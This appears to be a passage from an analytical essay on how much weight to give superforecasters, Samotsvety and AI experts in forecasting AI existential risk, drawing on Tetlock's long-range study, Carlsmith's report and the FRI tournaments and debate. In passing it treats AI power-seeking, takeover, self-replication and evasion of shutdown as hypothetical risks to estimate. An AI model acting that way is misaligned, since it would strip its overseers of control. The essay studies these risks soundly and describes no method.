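Long-range forecasts whose dates have passed would be more direct evidence, but there are few good ones. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that old forecasts were often too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody still collects the data. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for similar reasons.

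The best exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

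| Subject | Average Brier score, specialists | Average Brier score, generalists | Specialists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | Generalists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 23% | 45% |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 27% |

The specialists were clearly more accurate than the non-specialists on nuclear proliferation, but no more accurate on borders. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less, so their advantage doesn't seem to come from predicting trouble everywhere. Accuracy declined as the forecast period lengthened, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

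*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* analyses the same forecasts and reports that the specialists' lead on proliferation grew with the length of the forecast. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, specialists' 25-year proliferation forecasts gave the higher probability to the one that happened 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists. So people who are better over five years can still be better over 25, at least in the same subject.

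However, only three countries became declared nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Counting the 1988 and 1997 forecasts separately gives five correct answers of "yes" at 25 years, and in four of those cases the test came within the first ten years. The study therefore provides much less evidence about foreseeing changes more than ten years away.

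Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance.

They suggest that specialists did better on proliferation because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas the science of border change is less developed. AI risk seems to include both kinds of problem. The timing of AGI is partly a technical question, so specialist knowledge may help people forecast it years ahead. Later events depend on conflict, politics and the behaviour of systems that don't yet exist, and are probably at least as hard to foresee as border changes.

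The study doesn't help much in choosing between the superforecasters and Samotsvety. The long-range advantage it found came from knowledge of a particular subject rather than a good general record, and superforecasters did not yet exist as a group. The study gives some support to the view that a track record should be in the relevant field.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. That question is more like the AI question because it concerns a disaster with hardly any precedents.

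| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

There has been no such use, so the specialists scored better over the first 25 years. But their better record doesn't help a reader choose between the two groups' forecasts for the rest of the century, because their 50-year and 100-year estimates are almost the same. The superforecasters and Samotsvety, however, still disagree about 2100, so choosing between them would change the reader's estimate.

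A single event could also have reversed the ranking. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that this will happen whenever a disaster occurs that the top forecasters thought less likely than everyone else did. The XPT superforecasters could lose their good scores in the same way, since nobody has ever scored them on a catastrophe that occurred.

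For such risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 and one who said 0.1% gets 6.9. Their Brier penalties would be nearly identical, at 0.980 and 0.998. Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a stronger reason to consider whether a tiny probability should be even smaller, but we still can't use it to tell who is right until disasters happen.

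### If nothing happens by 2100

Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe by 2100 a 1% chance, another gives it 25%, and the century passes without one. The forecasters gave that outcome 99% and 75% respectively, so it favours the first by a factor of 0.99/0.75 = 1.32. A reader who began with equal confidence in the two would end up only 57% confident in the first.

It would take eleven independent outcomes of this kind to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1, since 1.32¹¹ is about 21, but humanity will go through this century only once. A catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by a factor of 25, but that information would come too late to be useful.

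The years since the XPT provide almost no evidence about which forecaster is right. If the 25% risk were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, four years without a catastrophe would favour the 1% forecaster by a factor of about 1.01. The true factor is probably smaller, because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's.

The superforecasters also put more than nine-tenths of this century's AI extinction risk after 2050, with median forecasts of 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts, whose medians were 1.1% and 3%, put a little under two-thirds of it there. Human survival to 2050 is only about 1.01 times as likely under the superforecasters' median as under the experts'.

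Some sceptics would not regard a safe century as proof that AI is safe. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director says that participants in its 2023 debate also estimated the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years. These included extinction and the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes are broader than the ones in the estimates for 2100, but the closeness of the two figures suggests that the sides disagree a good deal about when the danger will come.

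### The questions that resolve in 2030

The XPT's 2030 questions will resolve eight years after participants answered them. For two of these questions, participants gave the probability of an event related to AI. The last two columns give the factor by which each possible outcome would favour one group's median over the other's.

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters | AI experts | If it happens | If it doesn't |
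|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 9% | 9, for the experts | 1.09, for the superforecasters |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35, for the experts | 1.003, for the superforecasters |

A statement from Bostrom would be strong evidence that the experts had the better view of how soon AGI would come, but much weaker evidence that they had the better view of the danger. If he makes no such statement, that will hardly count in the superforecasters' favour, since the experts also thought a statement unlikely.

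Other questions cover AI's progress and its effects on the economy, including the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, spending on computer research in the United States, the share of American output from software and information services, and the share of people in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) who are working or looking for work. If that last share fell sharply because AI had replaced workers, forecasters who expected AI to transform society soon would gain credibility. But recessions and ageing populations also affect it, so a moderate change would be hard to interpret.

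If the superforecasters again beat the experts on climate technology but do worse on AI, that will be more evidence that they expect technology in general to change slowly. If they do better than the experts on AI this time, the errors of 2022 will look more like a single surprise. The question on public health emergencies is unlikely to show which group is more accurate, because both predicted about two emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths.

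FRI plans to check whether the most accurate forecasters on the first batch are also the most accurate on the 2030 questions. If they are, skill lasts at least eight years, and deferring to people with good short-run records will be easier to defend. If they aren't, the case for using those records to choose between estimates for 2100 will be even weaker.

FRI will also examine whether the most accurate forecasters for 2030 gave unusually high or low estimates of long-run risk. A clear pattern would be the first direct evidence from real outcomes linking either view to medium-range forecasting skill. But it could be misleading, because rapid AI progress would improve the worried participants' scores on many questions at once, even if they were wrong about what advanced AI would do, and a slowdown would do the same for the sceptics.

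A question from FRI's 2023 debate bears more directly on the danger. The question was whether, by 2030, an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09% after a "no", because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%. After a "yes", their estimate would still be far below the worried group's 20%.

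## Do study of the arguments and shared background explain the gap?

Samotsvety's forecasters may give high estimates of AI risk because they know more about the subject, or because the group attracted people who were already worried. If study explains the gap, other skilled forecasters who study the same arguments should arrive at similar numbers. If recruitment explains it, Samotsvety's estimates should be lower without the members who had ties to the worried community before they joined.

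### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Most of Samotsvety's members had read or at least skimmed it, and Good Judgment paid superforecasters to review it in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, funded that review through a $231,000 contract.

Carlsmith divides the risk into six steps, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Twenty-one superforecasters answered alone in September 2022, the month Samotsvety published its forecasts. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge each other, added more superforecasters, and collected final answers in May 2023.

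| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, September 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build advanced AI that plans and has strategic awareness | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than attractive versions that would seek power | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 30% | 25% |
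| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for his first three steps multiply to 21%, and the superforecasters' final answers for the same steps multiply to 42%. They thought it about twice as likely as he did that people would be able and eager to build such systems and would find the dangerous kind much easier to make. For the last three steps, his probabilities multiply to 25% and theirs to 0.5%. The superforecasters' lower overall estimate comes entirely from these later steps, so it can't be due to a belief that AI will stall.

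Samotsvety's members reacted very differently, and almost all of them put disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more. The comparable figure for the superforecasters is 0.5%, found by multiplying their final medians for the first five steps. Only two of the original 21 reviewers gave answers that multiply to at least 5%. Five of the reviewers put the overall risk of existential catastrophe at 5% or more, and a sixth answered "20% or around 0%".

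Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. One reviewer gave step probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but put the overall risk at 15%. Similarly, the overall median rose from 0.3% to 1% between the two rounds, while the product of the step medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. That product need not equal the overall median, and more people had joined by the second round, so it is unclear whether discussion made the superforecasters more worried.

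Splitting a risk into many steps may also push estimates down. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but six at 70% give 12%, so slightly lower estimates at each step more than halve the result. Good Judgment asked its reviewers about this problem. An earlier reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who raised the same worry, put the overall risk above 77%. Samotsvety's members read the same six-step argument, though, so the format doesn't explain why they reacted differently from Good Judgment's reviewers.

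### Whether knowledge of AI made a difference

Good Judgment classed ten of the original reviewers as AI experts. Their median overall estimate was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight other reviewers who gave a definite number. Three of the ten experts and two of the eleven non-experts gave at least 5%. FRI's researchers had guessed that Samotsvety's technical depth was a reason to trust it, but among these superforecasters, the AI experts did not give clearly higher estimates than the non-experts. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect of expertise.

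Good Judgment also asked directly about AGI catastrophe, which it defined as humanity going extinct or losing much of its future potential by 2200 because people lose control of AGI. The table compares the final answers with those of the XPT superforecasters and Samotsvety. The XPT superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction from any cause by 2200, while Samotsvety estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from AI with no end date.

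| Forecasters | AGI by 2070 | Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | 40% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Samotsvety | Between 32% and 73% | 38% | 12% to 28% |

Samotsvety's product is roughly 30 to 70 times the XPT superforecasters' but only 5 to 12 times Good Judgment's. Reading and discussing the report may explain some of the difference between the two groups of superforecasters. But Good Judgment's superforecasters answered after GPT-4's release, and their question covered more than extinction, so the effect of study alone is probably smaller than it appears from the table.

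Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. He said the arguments in their reviews had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone on such distant questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

The review shows that skilled forecasters can study the main argument for high risk, accept its early steps and still put the risk at about 1%. It can't show what the same people would have estimated after years of studying the subject. Forecasters also weren't randomly assigned to Samotsvety or Good Judgment, so the two groups may have differed before reading the report.

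### McCluskey's account of the tournament

Discussion with well-informed opponents might achieve more than reading. Peter McCluskey's account, which weakened Alexander's trust in the superforecasters, suggests that the XPT offered little such discussion. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI says its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories, so he may not have met them.

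The persuasion stages covered 59 questions, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned to them. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with a teammate who found it mysterious how AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the teammate began to think the problem was solvable. McCluskey guessed that the teammate had other doubts they never got to discuss.

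He also blamed himself. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent progress was hype, and he was not prepared to argue the point. He suspected mild peer pressure too, because 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction, compared with only 71 experts of all kinds.

One expert who took part, however, thought he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by pointing out considerations they had missed and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions. He conceded that this had little effect overall. According to McCluskey, the superforecasters as a whole became more sceptical about AI risk during the tournament.

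### FRI's debate between sceptics and worried experts

FRI designed its 2023 debate partly to find out whether more engagement would bring the sides closer to agreement. Open Philanthropy supported the project with a $150,000 grant. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account.

The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. Most also attended question sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle the dispute.

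| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion explains little of even this small convergence. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI after GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

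Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as moderate evidence that the dispute does not come from misunderstanding. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out the first point on that group's own list, that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because the sceptics' leading argument was the opposite, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Forecasters will start from a high or low estimate of the risk according to which of these they believe.

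The choice of participants also limits what we can conclude. FRI picked the sceptics from XPT participants who had given AI extinction less than 1% in that tournament, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. The 1% limit would have included the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, but it excluded more worried ones, who might have responded differently. FRI expected every member of the concerned group to give more than 10%, and it found them by asking Open Philanthropy's staff for names and then searching more widely. The debate therefore shows that 80 hours of work can fail to change committed sceptics' minds, but not how a typical superforecaster would respond.

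Hours spent on the project are also a poor measure of total study, because the concerned group included AI safety researchers who already knew the subject well. But if worry came mainly from knowing the arguments, the sceptics should have raised their estimates noticeably as they caught up, and they hardly did.

The two sides agreed about AI's abilities, as Carlsmith and Good Judgment's superforecasters largely had. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about the consequences. The median member of the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

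### What would change their minds

FRI and the participants suggested about 250 events by 2030 that might change someone's estimate, and the participants forecast the most promising ones. The table gives medians for some of them. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens |
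|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
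| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers changed theirs, the concerned group would cut its estimate to about a quarter of its original level, and the sceptics would leave theirs unchanged. If the superforecasters' estimate rose, the sceptics would raise their own tenfold. The concerned group's median would be 28% if that rise happened and 17% if it didn't.

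Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is a sensible one, that if people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something. But it also means that members of each side rely on the same few authorities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The sceptics gave more weight to demonstrations, and the concerned group gave more weight to theory. A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment would reduce the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. METR's finding would alarm the sceptics. Members of the concerned group disagreed about it because it would mean both that dangerous AI had arrived sooner and that testers were catching it. The answers to some popular questions, such as whether the US economy grows by 4% a year, would not change the median estimate in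 either group.

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals extinct. Neither starting point depends on having read more about AI, which helps explain why reading and debate did so little to narrow the gap.

Readers disagreed about how to interpret the concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments. One asked whether its members trust such arguments on every subject or only on AI, since trusting them only on AI would look like special pleading. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, and so needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the argument for AI risk has failed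 to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, which is a very bad sign for it.

That last reply has some merit, but it applies to both groups. Several members of the concerned group also had strong public forecasting records, and the sceptics failed to persuade them. The same reader would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all moved up to 1% or 2%. Good Judgment's superforecasters did give a median of 1% on Carlsmith's question, and a median of 6% assuming AGI by 2070, though individual answers varied widely.

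### Samotsvety's members with and without earlier ties

Samotsvety calculated separate figures for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

| Question | All eleven | The five |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI within twenty years | 32% | 26% |
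| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The five were slightly more confident than the whole group that AGI would arrive this century, but considerably less worried about AGI. If we ignore the removal of extreme answers, the other six must have averaged about 38% on takeover, with odds nearly four times those of the five. That is a large difference for a team whose members had similar records and mostly read the same report.

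Background still explains only part of the gap. In log-odds, the difference between 38% and 23% is just under a third of the difference between 38% and the 6% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave on the most similar question. A reader who discounts Samotsvety for its ties to effective altruism therefore has reason to lower its estimate, but not to replace it with the superforecasters'.

Even that fraction is uncertain. If Lifland also left out the highest and lowest of the five forecasts, as he did for the whole group, each of these figures is based on three people. The five are also an imperfect comparison group, because several became more involved in effective altruism after joining and all of them had colleagues who were worried about AI risk. People with earlier ties to effective altruism may also have studied AI risk for longer, so part of the difference within Samotsvety may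 be due to study rather than recruitment.

The XPT shows a similar imbalance: a far larger share of its experts than of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Attending one meetup is a weak sign of commitment, and 58% of the experts had never been to one, so the median estimate need not have come from an attendee. Attendees could still have raised the median, though. If they all gave higher estimates than every non-attendee, the median expert would be a non-attendee more worried than about six-sevenths of the other non-attendees. One reader also suspected that worried experts were more likely to volunteer.

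Differences in temperament may also contribute. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the debate, the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, and neither trait would be evidence of which side is right.

### Forecasters who leave

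Selection can also lower the superforecasters' estimate. A commenter on TeddyW's post suggested that forecasters who come to think AI is dangerous may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety. Those who remain would then be less worried about AI than equally skilled forecasters who left. Lifland is one example of such a move. He made his name on general forecasting platforms and later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

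But many alarmed forecasters would have to have left to explain the low median. Eighteen of the original 21 reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave a definite overall estimate, with a median of about 0.3%. Adding back five departed forecasters with very high estimates would raise the median only to 0.5%. Raising it to 5% would take nine, which would mean that a third of the original pool (9 of 27) had left. That seems unlikely, although nobody appears to have counted how many superforecasters moved into AI work.

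### Why the number of forecasters says little

Shared background also affects how much weight a large group deserves. Suppose every forecaster's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

If the forecasters were independent, the average of their *n* forecasts would have an error variance of σ²/*n*. Dividing σ² by the group's actual error variance, σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*, shows that the group carries as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent forecasters.

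| Correlation between errors | 11 forecasters are worth | 89 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as a common view of how fast the world changes. Averaging more people reduces only the other half. A group of any size is therefore no more accurate than two independent forecasters (1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation). The XPT's 89 superforecasters would then have a typical error only about 4% smaller than that of Samotsvety's eleven.

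Nobody knows the real correlations, because measuring errors requires knowing the true risk. Nor can anyone infer them from how much a group's members disagree. Samotsvety's members disagreed widely on takeover, but a shared mistake could have shifted all eleven answers in the same direction and left them just as spread out. The superforecasters may well be the more varied group. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2 and Samotsvety's had 0.5, they would be equivalent to 4.8 independent forecasters and Samotsvety to 1.8. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than their eight-to-one advantage in numbers.

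Adding people with a different background provides more information than adding more people of the same kind. Suppose members' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and are unrelated between groups. Giving the two groups equal weight is then equivalent to averaging 3.8 independent forecasters. Giving every person equal weight is equivalent to averaging only about 2.5, because the superforecasters' shared error dominates the result. Both groups had heard much the same arguments about AI, so they probably share some errors, which would reduce the benefit of combining them.
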